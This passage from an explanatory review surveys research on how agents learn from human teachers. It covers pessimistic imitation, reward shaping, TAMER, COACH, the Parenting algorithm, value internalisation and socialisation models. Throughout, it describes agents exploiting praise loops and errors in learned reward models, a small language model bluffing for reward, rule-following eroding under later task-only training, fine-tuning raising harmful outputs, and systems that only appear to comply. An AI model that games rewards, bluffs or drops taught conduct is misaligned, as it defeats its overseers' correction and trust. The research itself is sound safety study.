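For the same reason, an agent diverges at least as much from the pessimistic imitator as from the person. Any policy that stays within budget relative to the imitator therefore also stays within budget relative to the person, which an ordinary Bayesian imitator cannot guarantee. With any finite budget, the agent cannot do anything the person would never do. Cohen and colleagues describe this as a change from "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" to "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

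The guarantee holds even when the agent cannot start over after a mistake. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda illustrate this setting with a driver who has only one car, in contrast to one who gets a new car after each crash. They also prove that if an event is unlikely enough with the person in control, it remains unlikely with the imitator in control. But this bound tightens very slowly, so it is informative only for events that the person would almost never cause.

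In their toy example, the imitator stands in for a travel agent who chooses restaurants for three fussy clients. It considers about half a million possible explanations of the travel agent's choices. Over 32,768 time steps, the imitator asked for help about 487 times on average, or about 4% of the roughly 12,300 recommendations it had to make. None of the clients quit in any of the 20 runs.

The theory promises much less. It shows that the cubes of the probabilities of asking, added up over all time, have an expected total of at most

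|A| α⁻³ (24/w + 12)

where |A| is the number of actions. Because the total is finite, requests must become rarer, though they need never stop. But α has to be smaller than w, so the bound grows with at least the fourth power of 1/w. For the travel agency, if all the accounts start with equal weight, it comes to about 2 × 10⁵⁰. The imitator's modest number of requests in that example is more encouraging than the bound, but it comes from a problem with only three clients and twelve unknown probabilities.

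Designers also have to choose α without knowing w. The models the imitator considers must include the true model of the person. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda concede that this is often unrealistic, since no computer model matches a person exactly. If every model misses the same habit, the imitator can be confidently wrong and will not ask the person for help.

Nobody has a practical way to run this imitator at the scale of a modern language model. Training several models and taking the lowest of their probabilities might approximate it. Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend this approximation where a mistake could be catastrophic, unless there is a strong argument that the models cover every serious possibility. They also accept that the method would limit how far an agent could surpass people, because some of the best strategies may be ones no person would try. A person also has to remain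 available, because an agent that finds no acceptable action has to stop and wait for an answer.

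## How does praise or blame from a teacher change what an agent learns?

A person available to answer an agent's questions can also comment on its actions. The simplest way to use these comments is reward shaping, which adds rewards based on them to the task reward. In the room with the vase, however, well-meant praise made the robot circle forever.

### Praise that cannot mislead

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified additions that never cause this problem. They are the potential shaping terms that also make rewards hard to infer from behaviour, built from a potential Φ that gives each state a number:

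F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over an episode that passes through the states s₀, s₁, …, s_T, the discounted additions come to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γ^(T−1)[γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_(T−1))] = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once, so only the first and last terms remain. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) explains that the starting state does not depend on the policy, and that the last term vanishes in an endless task if γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded. If the episode ends, the designer can set Φ to zero in the final state. Every policy's total then changes by the same amount, −Φ(s₀), so the best policy does not change.

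Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of added reward, apart from a rescaling of the original, can make a worse policy earn the most reward unless the designer knows more about the environment.

A scolding for breaking the vase can take the safe form. Let Φ be −1 from when the vase breaks until the robot leaves, and 0 at all other times. On the straight line, the robot loses 0.9 when it breaks the vase, gains 0.1 on the next move and gains 1 when it leaves through the door. After discounting, these add up to −0.81 + 0.081 + 0.729 = 0. The robot recovers the whole penalty, so the straight line is still worth 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the detour.

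Shaping of this kind can still affect how the robot learns. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with these extra rewards makes the same updates as one without them that starts with Φ added to its Q estimates. The scolded robot would learn as if it had started with low Q estimates for rooms with broken vases, which experience would then correct.

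Researchers have tried to extend the guarantee to any feedback a teacher might give. According to *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), Harutyunyan and colleagues published a method in 2015 for converting any reward into a potential, but Behboudian and colleagues showed in 2022 that the conversion can change the best policy. Behboudian and colleagues instead shrink the extra reward to zero during training, which restores the guarantee but also removes any value the teacher was trying to add.

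### Praise that an agent can exploit

Suppose a teacher praises an agent each time it passes through a doorway, and the agent counts this as a reward of 1. One step beyond the doorway is a goal worth 1.5, which ends the episode. The agent can also turn back and pass through the doorway again every four steps. With γ at 0.9, the two plans are worth the following from the first time it passes through:

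- Circling: 1 + 0.9⁴ + 0.9⁸ + … = 1 / (1 − 0.9⁴) ≈ 2.91
- Finishing: 1 + 0.9 × 1.5 = 2.35

The best policy never reaches the goal. The teacher could fix this by reducing the praise to below about 0.71, or by deducting more than about 0.21 each time the agent turns back. Basing the praise on a potential, Φ, fixes it automatically. If Φ is 1.11 at the doorway and 0 everywhere else, arriving adds 1 to the reward and leaving subtracts 1.11, so circling is worth nothing and finishing is worth 1.35, just as they would be without praise.

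A teacher who wants the robot to care about vases cannot rely on this protection. The task reward favours breaking the vase, so the teacher's feedback must change the best policy to one that takes the detour. Feedback that can do this may also be open to exploitation, depending on its design. A one-off penalty of 1 for breaking the vase works and creates no loop, but a small reward for every step beside an unbroken vase creates a loop the robot can exploit.

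### What people mean by praise

People do not naturally avoid creating such loops. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, asked 39 people to help train virtual dogs to follow a path to a house and keep out of the garden. Each dog took one step, and the participant responded on a scale from a mild electric shock (−1) to a few treats (+1), with scolding and praise in between. Thirty-six of them gave feedback that a dog could exploit by walking in a loop.

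One such loop led up the path, down through the garden and back to the start. The dog earned an average of 1.20 per lap, because the rewards for walking along the path and leaving the garden outweighed the punishments for entering it. A dog that maximised reward would therefore have had a reason to keep walking through the garden.

Ho and colleagues concluded that people use praise and blame mainly to communicate which actions are right. They found two common styles. Some teachers rewarded correct steps and punished incorrect ones, while others rewarded any step onto the path, even one that led away from the house.

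In a later experiment, 180 people trained learning programs over ten simulated days. Some programs maximised the feedback they received, and others treated it as evidence about the behaviour the teacher wanted. Both kinds learned to stay on the path, but only the second kind consistently went into the house. Teachers whose programs were collecting praise on the path did not reduce that praise any more than other teachers did.

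People give less praise as a learner improves. In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015), 37 people trained one dog over eight simulated days. Their praise for correct steps fell but stayed positive, and the dog still earned 0.67 on average when it walked the loop through the garden on the last day. Punishment seems to work as communication too. In *Punishment*, participants expected a punishment that carried a message without imposing a loss to be as effective as one that imposed a loss.

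### Treating feedback as a judgement

If people mean praise as a comment on an action, an agent should not add it up over time. *TAMER* (Knox and Stone, 2008) describes an agent that learns to predict the trainer's feedback for each action in each situation, then takes the action with the highest prediction. It ignores feedback it might collect later, since the trainer has presumably considered the action's long-term effects. At the doorway, it goes on to the goal as long as it predicts more praise for that step than for turning back. In Tetris, TAMER agents cleared an average of more than 50 lines by their third game and learned about ten times as fast as the best agents of the time that learned without a trainer.

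What a TAMER agent learns still depends on how the teacher gives feedback. If the teacher praises every step onto the path, in either direction, the agent has no reason to head for the house.

The feedback people give for an action can depend on how the learner behaved before, so it is wrong to assume that the same action always deserves the same feedback. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) showed this in an experiment where participants trained a virtual dog. In earlier episodes the dog had been "bad" (it walked straight through forbidden cells), "alright" (it avoided them by a roundabout route) or "good" (it took the shortest permitted route). In the final episode, every dog took the roundabout route. On a scale from −50 to 50, the average response to its first step was 9.8 if the dog had been bad, −18.3 if it had been alright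 and −10.8 if it had been good.

People were judging the step against what they had come to expect. MacGlashan and colleagues model this with the advantage function:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here Q is the value of taking action a and then following the agent's current policy, and V is the value of following that policy from the start. If breaking the vase carries a penalty of 1, and the robot always walks into the vase from the cell just before it but acts sensibly everywhere else, then stepping back from that cell has an advantage of about 0.53 − (−0.19) = 0.72 and deserves praise. Once the robot has learned to step up onto the detour, which is worth 0.66, stepping back has a slightly negative advantage and deserves mild blame. The advantage of stepping up falls to zero as that move becomes a habit, which matches the way people taper their praise.

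Their algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), uses the feedback f directly to change the policy's parameters θ:

θ ← θ + α f ∇ log π(a | s)

In COACH, an algorithm for learning from a human teacher, praise makes an action more likely, blame makes it less likely, and silence changes nothing. People react 0.2 to 0.8 seconds late, so the version for robots applies each piece of feedback to a slightly earlier action. MacGlashan and colleagues used this version to teach five behaviours to a small wheeled robot that made a decision every 33 milliseconds. They also describe a case in which an agent trained with TAMER, another method for learning from human feedback, could unlearn behaviour it had learned well if the teacher gradually praises it less.

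What an agent learns also depends on how well the feedback suits its learning algorithm. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) found that the COACH algorithm can settle on inferior behaviour when feedback reflects the reward, the right action or the advantage. They proved that a modified version, E-COACH, converges for all three types of feedback.

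Policy shaping keeps the task reward separate from the teacher's feedback. The agent learns from its reward as usual, but when choosing an action it also uses the teacher's comments as evidence about which action is right. Suppose the comments are correct 80% of the time. Two favourable comments raise the probability that an action is right from 50% to 0.8² / (0.8² + 0.2²), or 94%, and two unfavourable ones lower it to 6%. If the robot's own learning gives a 90% probability to walking into the vase and 10% to stepping up, two unfavourable comments on the first and two favourable ones on the second change these probabilities to about 36% and 64%. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also recommends using advice about actions to influence the agent's choice without changing the reward.

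With any of these methods, an agent can't gain by collecting praise in a loop, but it may learn a narrower lesson. A comment about stepping up in front of this vase applies to that step. The robot can extend the lesson to other rooms only if its model identifies the vase as the reason for the comment; otherwise, the teacher has corrected a behaviour without teaching a value.

### Separating "effective" from "acceptable"

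Praise also becomes ambiguous when one comment has to judge both how effective an action is and whether it is acceptable. Walking through the vase, for example, is an efficient way to reach the door but unacceptable. *Teaching Social Behavior through Human Reinforcement for Ad hoc Teamwork* (Alkoby, Rath and Stone, 2019) gives the teacher a separate channel for each judgement. Its framework, STAR (Socially Training Agents via Reinforcement), extends TAMER. The agent learns one model that scores how effective an action is and another that classifies it as permissible or not. It then chooses the most effective action that the second model classifies as permissible.

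A gain in efficiency can outweigh a penalty but not a filter of this kind. With a penalty of 0.1 for breaking the vase, the straight line would still be the robot's best route, but a filter that had learned to reject breakage would block that route whatever the reward.

Alkoby and colleagues tested STAR in a version of Tetris where two agents took turns and tried to clear rows together. Each agent liked some pairs of neighbouring colours and disliked others. A move was unacceptable under one social code if it left the team as a whole worse off in colour preferences, and under a stricter code if it harmed any other agent.

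| Feedback the agents received | Rows cleared | Permissible moves |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness only | Most | Few |
| Acceptability only | Fewest | Most |
| Both, blended into one signal | Nearly as many as with effectiveness only | Few |
| Both, on separate channels | Close to the maximum possible under the code by the last three games | Increased with training |

The blended signal taught the agents little about the social code. TAMER would receive this signal from a teacher who cared about both questions. The result covers only ten games, and the feedback came from a program based on a policy that a person had taught.

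STAR also assumes that the line between permissible and unacceptable actions is clear, that the team agrees on it, and that every situation offers at least one permissible action. The agent learns the team's code without judging whether it is a good one. Alkoby and colleagues exclude actions that could cause real harm, which they think the law or another outright ban should handle.

### The Parenting algorithm

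*PARENTING* (Frye and Feige, 2019) focuses mainly on harmful actions. Its algorithm combines four ways of learning from a human "parent", each loosely modelled on how people raise children.

The first is guidance, which resembles stopping a toddler who is about to do something dangerous. When the agent's immediate surroundings are unfamiliar, it pauses and proposes two actions. The parent can choose one, accept either or reject both. If the agent has already asked f times in similar surroundings, it asks again with probability p^f, so it always asks the first time. With p at 0.5, the probability halves after each question, while with p at 0.99 it is still about 61% after fifty questions.

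In familiar surroundings, the agent records short clips of its behaviour and shows the parent pairs of clips that start in the same state but with different first actions. It then learns from which clip the parent prefers.

The third component, direct policy learning, uses the answers from both sources. For two first actions a₀ and a₁, the agent treats

π(a₀ | s) / [π(a₀ | s) + π(a₁ | s)]

as the probability that the parent prefers a₀, and adjusts its policy to predict the answers. It does not infer a reward, so there is no learned reward for it to hack.

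Frye and Feige give an example of how an inferred reward can go wrong. Suppose a parent compares clips of equal length, and the agent infers a reward of 1 for reaching a goal and −1 for an irreversible side effect. A harmful five-step route to the goal earns 0 in total, and a safe seven-step route earns 1. Subtracting 1 from the reward for every step would fit the parent's answers equally well, because it lowers both clips' totals by the same amount. But the routes differ in length, so the harmful one would then earn −5 and the safe one −6, and an agent that maximised this reward would take the harmful route.

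With direct policy learning alone, the agent could learn only what the parent can recognise one step at a time. In the fourth component, maturation, the agent moves on to longer clips once it has learned to choose single actions well. It shows clips of two actions, then three, and so on. In a two-action clip, the agent tries a new first action and follows it with a second action it has already learned to choose. The parent may not see the point of the first action alone but can see what it leads to. Frye and Feige prove that with perfect feedback this amounts to value iteration, a standard method that finds the best policy by planning one step further ahead each time.

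### From gridworlds to a fallible parent

Frye and Feige tested Parenting on five of the AI Safety Gridworlds. In the first, an agent had to reach a goal without falling into water. They trained each version from scratch 1,000 times and counted how often it fell in before it learned the best policy.

| Method | Average deaths | Guidance questions | Preference questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 2,300 | none | none |
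| Direct policy learning without guidance | 47 | none | 51 |
| Parenting, p = 0.5 | 15 | 25 | 6 |
| Parenting, p = 0.99 | 0.6 | 49 | 0 |

In the last version, the agent asked roughly as many questions as in direct policy learning without guidance, but there were almost no deaths because the parent answered before the agent acted.

Another gridworld contains a button that removes the risk of a human interruption. After 50 questions, the parented agent never pressed it in 100 trials. In a third gridworld, the quickest route pushes a box into a corner, and it can't be retrieved. Agents already taught in 20 or 40 similar rooms needed fewer questions to behave safely in ten new ones. In a gridworld where the supervisor sometimes leaves, the agent never took the forbidden shortcut in 100 trials, though whether behaviour lasts without a teacher is a separate question.

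In the remaining gridworld, the agent outperformed its parent. It had to water dry plants, but stepping into a bucket made every plant look watered. The parent's policy, a clockwise walk round the garden, watered about two plants in ten steps. An ordinary reinforcement learner watered more than five, but only after the researchers had removed the bucket. The parented agent learned from the parent's preferences between clips of increasing length, and it came close to the best possible score with the bucket still there. The parent never preferred a clip in which the agent stepped into the bucket.

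All of this depends on the parent understanding the dangers. A parent who does not know that the water is deep will approve a step into it. Maturation makes this harder because the parent has to spot harm in strategies they would not have thought of, including harm that appears only after the clip ends. Guidance can also miss dangers. In the gridworlds, the agent judged familiarity from the four neighbouring cells, so it could fail to ask about a danger further away.

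The parent in these experiments was also a program with perfect judgement. It compared each clip with what its own safe policy would have earned, whereas the participants in MacGlashan and colleagues' study judged the dog against its past behaviour. Frye and Feige acknowledge that their approach needs testing with real people.

### Asking for the reason as well

In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) had real people teach an agent to drive in a racing game without going onto the grass. Their method, DROPJ, first trains a simulator on recordings of past driving. A person then drives in the simulator for about five minutes, deliberately making some mistakes. Next, the person looks at pairs of clips from these drives and marks each clip as safe or unsafe. If both are safe, the person also chooses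 the better one.

The teacher's preferences between pairs of clips train a reward model. If only one clip is safe, the label in its favour is 1, but a preference between two safe clips gets a label of 0.75. The model predicts preferences from the difference in total reward between two clips, and a label of 0.75 corresponds to a difference of log 3, or about 1.1. No finite difference produces a prediction of exactly 1, so training keeps pushing the rewards of safe and unsafe clips further apart. When the agent drives in the game itself, it tries out many sequences of actions in the simulator, picks the one with the highest predicted reward, carries out the first few actions and plans again.

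DROPJ's agent trained entirely in the simulator, so it never drove on the game's grass during training, while a conventional agent that learned in the game spent about 50,000 steps there. After 500 comparisons, which took just over an hour, DROPJ's agent also drove on the grass significantly less than agents trained on preferences without safety judgements. It slowed down for bends and, as one would expect of a more cautious agent, scored lower than the best of those agents.

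When the road had both potholes and other cars, the researchers could make the agent more careful about one hazard by giving it a larger weight. However, the hazards interacted, so reducing the weight on collisions meant that other cars knocked the agent into potholes more often.

The method tolerated many mistakes about which of two safe clips was better. Even with 60% of those answers corrupted, the agent stayed almost entirely off the grass. Mistakes about clips that contained unsafe driving were far more damaging, and performance collapsed once more than about 15% of those answers were wrong. Two people who labelled the same clips disagreed on only about 2% of the unsafe cases that both had answered, but grass is easy to recognise. The simulator also needs recordings that include past failures or controlled unsafe driving, so the agent's ability to avoid the grass during training depends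 partly on earlier unsafe driving by others.

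## Does the behaviour last when the teacher is gone?

Suppose a teacher scolds the robot whenever it breaks the vase, and the robot counts each scolding as a reward of −1, which is enough to make it go round the vase. After the teacher leaves, the robot keeps learning from the task reward, and an occasional random move takes it into the vase. Nobody scolds it, so its estimate of that move's value climbs from −0.19 towards 0.81. With a learning rate of 0.1, the estimate passes 0.66, the value of the detour, after 18 breakages, and the robot goes back to the straight line.

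The robot's reward changed when the teacher left, and it learned the best policy for the new reward, so the change in its behaviour is not a malfunction. Freezing the policy when the teacher leaves would preserve the detour, but the robot could then learn nothing about new rooms.

### Learning to predict the teacher

People often keep the values they grew up with after their parents stop enforcing them. In *Value Internalization*, Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024) propose that a learner keeps its values by building a model of its caregiver's reactions and using that model as a source of reward when the caregiver is away.

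The experiment used a grid of five rows and five columns, with a green square and three obstacles in random places. The agent can turn on the spot without penalty or move forward with a penalty of 0.045. In the socialisation phase, which lasts 6,000 episodes of 20 steps, a caregiver gives the agent a reward of 0.4 each time it reaches the green square, and the grid is then rearranged at random. In the autonomous phase, the caregiver is absent and the agent keeps learning.

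An ordinary agent trained with PPO learned to reach the square, but its performance fell rapidly to zero once the caregiver left. Reaching a square three moves away had brought a reward of 0.4 and a penalty of 0.135. Without the caregiver, the same trip brought only the penalty, so turning on the spot became the best policy.

Rong and Kleiman-Weiner then added an internalised reward model, a second neural network that predicts the caregiver's reward from the situation and the action. The agent stores the rewards it receives during socialisation and trains the network on them. Most steps earn no praise, so each training batch contains a balanced mix of reward sizes. The agent's utility becomes

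U = R_e + P·R_s + (1 − P)·R_i

Here R_e is the reward from the environment, R_s is the caregiver's reward and R_i is the network's prediction of R_s. P is 1 when the caregiver is present and 0 otherwise, so the prediction replaces the caregiver's reward when the caregiver leaves. Over ten random seeds, agents with this model kept reaching the square as often as agents whose caregiver had stayed.

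A frozen policy would also have passed that test. In a harder test, agents trained with a caregiver and one obstacle, then spent 6,000 episodes among five obstacles, learning only from their own predictions. They did significantly better than agents with frozen policies. Their scores did not differ significantly from those of agents that still received the caregiver's real rewards, though with only ten seeds, a small difference could easily go undetected.

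Rong and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that the reward model can generalise sooner than the policy because recognising that a move reaches the green square is easier than finding a whole route. In terms of the vase example, a frozen policy preserves a behaviour, while the reward model preserves something closer to a value.

The method also worked when the caregiver rewarded helping. In this version, a boulder blocked a second player's way to the green square, and only the agent could move it. The caregiver rewarded the agent when the other player reached the square. After the caregiver left, ordinary agents stopped helping, while agents with the internalised model continued to help in grids they had not seen before.

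### A poor copy of the teacher

The agent optimises whatever the reward model predicts, including its mistakes. When Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained the reward model on one twelfth of the data, the agent's internal reward rose after the caregiver left, but the agent reached the green square less often. It had found loops that the model wrongly rewarded, a form of reward hacking in which the agent exploits errors in what it learned from the teacher.

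More feedback makes such errors rarer. In the grid, each doubling of the number of social rewards cut the model's prediction error about tenfold. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner propose that a learner is ready for independence when a slightly better model is no longer worth the extra feedback. That rule is hard to apply to safety, because someone has to estimate how much damage the remaining errors could do in situations the learner has not yet encountered.

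An accurate model can also preserve the wrong lesson. A caregiver might praise the agent for moving the boulder, since its part in helping is then over. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner point out that the agent would then learn to value moving boulders rather than the other player's success. In their experiments, the caregiver was a program that always rewarded the final outcome, so the agent did not have to work out what the praise meant.

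The robot in the room with the vase would also have to break some vases in front of the teacher to collect examples of scolding, and its model would have to predict a penalty large enough to make the detour worthwhile.

### When silence does not mean zero

The unlearning begins because the agent treats a missing reaction as a reward of zero. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) uses a framework that distinguishes a reward the agent can't see from a reward of zero. A monitor, such as a human supervisor, either shows the agent its true reward or shows it nothing. If the supervisor leaves, the task stays the same, and the agent should still maximise the rewards it can no longer see.

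An agent can fill these gaps with a learned reward model, much as Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's agent does. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) describes an earlier version of this approach, by Parisi and colleagues, that provably converges to the best policy. The proof requires that there are finitely many situations and actions and that the agent can observe every reward under some circumstances.

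Kazemipour and colleagues have the agent assume the worst about rewards it can never observe. In their example, going up leads to gold bars, and going left leads to either a snake or a more valuable treasure chest, but the agent never sees which, so it settles for the gold. The same rule could eventually make a robot careful with vases when it does not know whether anyone minds them being broken. But the robot would break several first, because the agent becomes cautious only after trying an action enough times to be confident that its reward will stay hidden.

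### Socialisation by counting

After Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's caregiver left, the only incentive against the taught behaviour was a small penalty for moving. In *Alignment by Socialization*, Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) study a harsher case, in which later training rewards exactly what people never rewarded.

The agent exists as many copies, which together form a lineage. In each situation, a copy takes either the task action, which completes its assignment, or the conduct action, which follows a rule. For example, if someone asks an assistant for a document, sending it is the task action and withholding it is the conduct action. In each generation, people reward one of the two actions, and their choice applies to every copy. Each copy that took the rewarded action leaves m copies in the next generation, and the rest leave none.

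Suppose people reward the task action 80% of the time. A single copy does best by always taking it, but if every copy did so, the lineage would die out the first time people rewarded conduct. If a share f of the copies takes the task action, the lineage's size changes by a factor of mf when people reward the task and m(1 − f) when they reward conduct. Over ten generations, eight of one kind and two of the other, the total factor is

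m¹⁰ f⁸ (1 − f)²

The lineage ends up largest when f, the share of its copies sent to the task, is 0.8. If it sent 95% of its copies to the task, it would end up about a quarter as large. In general, the fastest-growing lineage takes each action as often as people reward it, which is called probability matching. In this example, that strategy grows fastest even though each copy succeeds only 68% of the time. In situations where people never reward the task action, the fastest-growing lineage sends no copies to the task.

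Matching is advantageous because all the copies receive the same verdict. If a different user judged each copy independently, always taking the task action would be best. If the copies shared a verdict in only half of the generations, the best share of task actions would be about 88%.

People's reward frequencies are usually unknown in advance, so the learned policy estimates them by counting. If a situation has arisen n times and people rewarded the task action k times, the agent takes that action with probability

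(α + k) / (α + β + n)

The numbers α and β act as imaginary earlier observations and set the agent's starting tendency, which is 50% when both are 1. As n grows, the fraction approaches the rate at which people reward the task. Brennan and colleagues call this process socialisation when people supply the rewards.

They compare the counting agent with a policy that gives the task and the rule fixed weights. Such a policy breaks the rule when the task is valuable enough. Similarly, for the robot with a penalty of 1 for breaking the vase, the straight line would again be the best route if the reward at the door were more than about 6.5. The counting agent ignores how much a task is worth, so its behaviour changes only when a different action earns the reward.

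### How task-only training undoes it

Suppose an agent has met a situation n_H times among people, who rewarded the conduct action every time. It then moves to a sandbox, a training environment where an automatic scorer rewards only task completion. After n exposures there, the probability that it takes the task action, and so breaks the rule, is

(α + n) / (α + β + n_H + n)

If α and β are both 1 and the agent has had 100 conduct exposures, this value starts at 1/102, or about 1%. It rises to 13/114, or about 11%, after 12 task-only exposures, and to 50% after 100. Reversing the agent's usual behaviour therefore takes as many exposures as establishing it did.

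The first violation comes much sooner. After 10 conduct exposures, the chances of a violation at the first four task-only exposures are 1/12, 2/13, 3/14 and 4/15. The probability of avoiding all four is

11/12 × 11/13 × 11/14 × 11/15 ≈ 0.45

so a violation by the fourth exposure is more likely than not. The table gives the same figures for more experienced agents, and for agents that forget.

| Memory | Conduct exposures | Task-only exposures until reversal | First violation likely after |
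|---|---|---|---|
| Counts everything | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| Counts everything | 100 | 100 | 12 |
| Counts everything | 1,000 | 1,000 | 37 |
| Forgets | 10 | 5 | 3 |
| Forgets | Unlimited | 7 | 5 |

For agents that count everything, the time to a likely first violation grows with the square root of n_H, the amount of human experience. With 100 times as much of it, reversal takes 100 times as long, but a first violation is likely after only about nine times as long. This assumes that an evaluator checks one copy of the agent at each exposure. If the evaluator checked 100 copies running at once, even an agent with 1,000 conduct exposures would probably show a violation by the fourth exposure checked.

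The early violations depend on how harshly selection penalises refusals. Brennan and colleagues also consider milder selection, in which a copy that refuses a task people wanted still leaves half as many copies as one that accepts it. The best policy is then to take the task action only when people reward it more than half the time. An agent that counted in the same way but followed this policy would commit no violations in its first 100 task-only exposures after 100 conduct exposures. Matching leads to violations because it makes a lineage hedge by sometimes taking the task action, even in situations where the rule is right.

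### Forgetting works in both directions

After each exposure, the forgetful agent in the table moves its probability of taking the task action 10% of the way towards the latest outcome, and it keeps no counts. Even if unlimited socialisation has brought that probability to zero, seven task-only exposures raise it to 1 − 0.9⁷, or 52%.

Forgetting helps when people's standards change, as Hadfield argues they do. An agent that counts every opinion gives old ones as much weight as recent ones, while a forgetful agent soon adjusts to the new standards. But the forgetful agent stays socialised only if it keeps returning to people.

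A long memory also preserves bad habits. If the sandbox comes first and lasts 100 exposures, the counting agent violates the rule 99% of the time when it first meets people. It then needs 100 conduct exposures to get back to 50%, because its behaviour depends only on the total exposures of each kind, not their order.

### Learned rules and built-in bans

A designer could avoid reversal by making an action unavailable. Brennan and colleagues treat such a ban as the extreme case of a strong starting assumption. The agent starts as if people had already rewarded the conduct action β times, so a higher β makes the assumption stronger, and an infinite β is a ban that no experience can change.

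The table shows results under different assumptions over 139 exposures to one situation. The middle two columns assume the designer is right that people never reward the task action, and the third column gives the chance that none of 100 copies commits a violation. The last column assumes the designer is wrong and people reward the task action 5% of the time. In that case, a deployment fails if none of its 100 copies takes the task action on an occasion when people reward it.

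| Starting assumption | Rule right: expected violations per copy | Rule right: no violation by any copy | Rule wrong: deployment survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 4.5 | Below 0.01% | 92% |
| β = 100 | 0.87 | Below 0.01% | 31% |
| β = 10,000 | 0.014 | 25% | 0.1% |
| Prohibition | 0 | 100% | 0.1% |

The assumptions that protect best when the rule is right do worst when it is wrong. Brennan and colleagues conclude that designers should prohibit an action where they are sure people never want it, and otherwise let the agent learn. They also advise against general bans, which would stop the robot from smashing the pot that the potters rejected.

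For safety, the last column deserves less weight than the others, because it measures whether a product survives and counts an unwanted refusal as fatal. An unwanted refusal is easier to remedy than a broken vase, since potters can smash their own pot if the robot declines. The model also leaves out the option of asking, which the Parenting algorithm and the pessimistic imitator both use when they are unsure. An agent that could ask would not have to choose between risking a violation and risking a mistaken refusal.

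### Small neural networks

Real agents do not keep a table of counts, so Brennan and colleagues trained small neural networks, with two hidden layers of 32 units, on 144 situations that differed in how much the task and the rule mattered. In 60 of them, people never rewarded the task action. The networks encountered each situation about 139 times with human rewards and then about 21 times in a sandbox.

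Some networks learned to predict which action people would reward. Others used REINFORCE, a simple policy-gradient method, to make their own rewarded actions more likely. Each kind trained either on only the newest observation or with full replay, which draws examples from everything the network has seen. The table gives averages over five seeds. Its last column, measured before the learners entered the sandbox, shows how often each one broke a rule when the task was worth twice as much as anything it had met.

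| Learner | Violations after the sandbox | Violations at unfamiliar stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Counting policy | 13% | 50% |
| Predicts rewards, full replay | 12% | 9% |
| Predicts rewards, newest only | Over 99% | 8% |
| REINFORCE, full replay | At most 0.01% | 69% |
| REINFORCE, newest only | 100% | 83% |

The counting policy scores 50% in the last column because it treats an unfamiliar situation as entirely new and reverts to its starting tendency. The predicting networks generalised better on average, but results for individual seeds ranged from below 0.1% to 29%. The REINFORCE network with full replay kept to the rule best in the sandbox, so a test in familiar situations would have ranked it safest, but it usually broke the rule when the stakes were higher.

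The predicting network with full replay also followed the theory at other amounts of conduct exposure. With about 14 conduct exposures, it reversed after 15 task-only exposures, and a first violation was likely after 6. With about 139, it reversed after 129, and a first violation was likely after 16. With about 1,389, it reversed after 1,197, and a first violation was likely after 48. Without replay, it reversed after one task-only exposure, however long it had spent among people.

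During the sandbox phase, the network trained on more than the task because it also replayed stored observations. Even at the end, about 87% of these came from people, so the network was still training mostly on human judgements. This suggests that later training should keep including human-judged examples. The experiment gives no reason to expect earlier socialisation to last without them. Brennan and colleagues propose a similar test on a language model but have not run it.

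### When later training rewards something else

Later training does not always reward violations. In *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) tested language models on harmful requests before and after further training in maths or coding. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers lowered the share of harmful responses by about 3 percentage points on average. In two models trained instead to reproduce reference answers, the share rose by about 25 points.

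Much of the improvement in the first average came from a maths model that had been very harmful to begin with. A larger model, already tuned to follow instructions, got worse on one set of requests, with harmful responses rising from 9.9% to 15.7% after reinforcement learning.

Cho and colleagues also explain when safe behaviour should last. Under a penalty for departing from the original model, the best policy multiplies the original probability of each kind of answer by exp(g/λ), where g is its chance of success and λ is the strength of the penalty. If success has nothing to do with safety, safe and unsafe answers gain equally, so their proportions stay the same. That condition plausibly holds for arithmetic, but it fails in the room with the vase because the unsafe route is quicker.

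Good behaviour can also last because earlier training has made it a good way to earn reward. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained a small language model to judge whether a conclusion followed from a set of facts and rules. Saying that it followed always earned some reward, even without a valid proof, so the model could bluff. Saying that it did not follow earned more, but only if a program accepted the model's supporting evidence.

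When the reward was slightly too low to make honesty worthwhile at the start of training, the model's honesty fell to between 4% and 15% during training and was at most 47% after 160 steps. When the model was first trained with a reward given only for justified answers, and then moved to the same low reward, it stayed at least 67% honest in all three runs. The first phase had raised its success rate at justifying the honest answer from 66% to 77%, which lifted the expected reward for honesty from 8% below that for bluffing to about 7% above it. A program supplied the reward, not a teacher, but a teacher could use the same approach by training a learner until the safe way of doing a task is also the easy one.

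### Who keeps rewarding good conduct

If safe conduct continues to put an agent at a disadvantage, someone has to keep rewarding it. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models what happens when AI systems compete to spread and people can help the ones that benefit them, for example by restoring them after a failure. Good conduct that people establish through restrictions erodes once the restrictions end, unless people's help continues to favour it. That help may dwindle, because telling good systems from bad ones takes effort while everyone shares the benefits, so each person has a reason to leave the work to others. Harsher penalties can't simply replace this help, because when evaluation is imperfect they can favour systems that only appear to comply.

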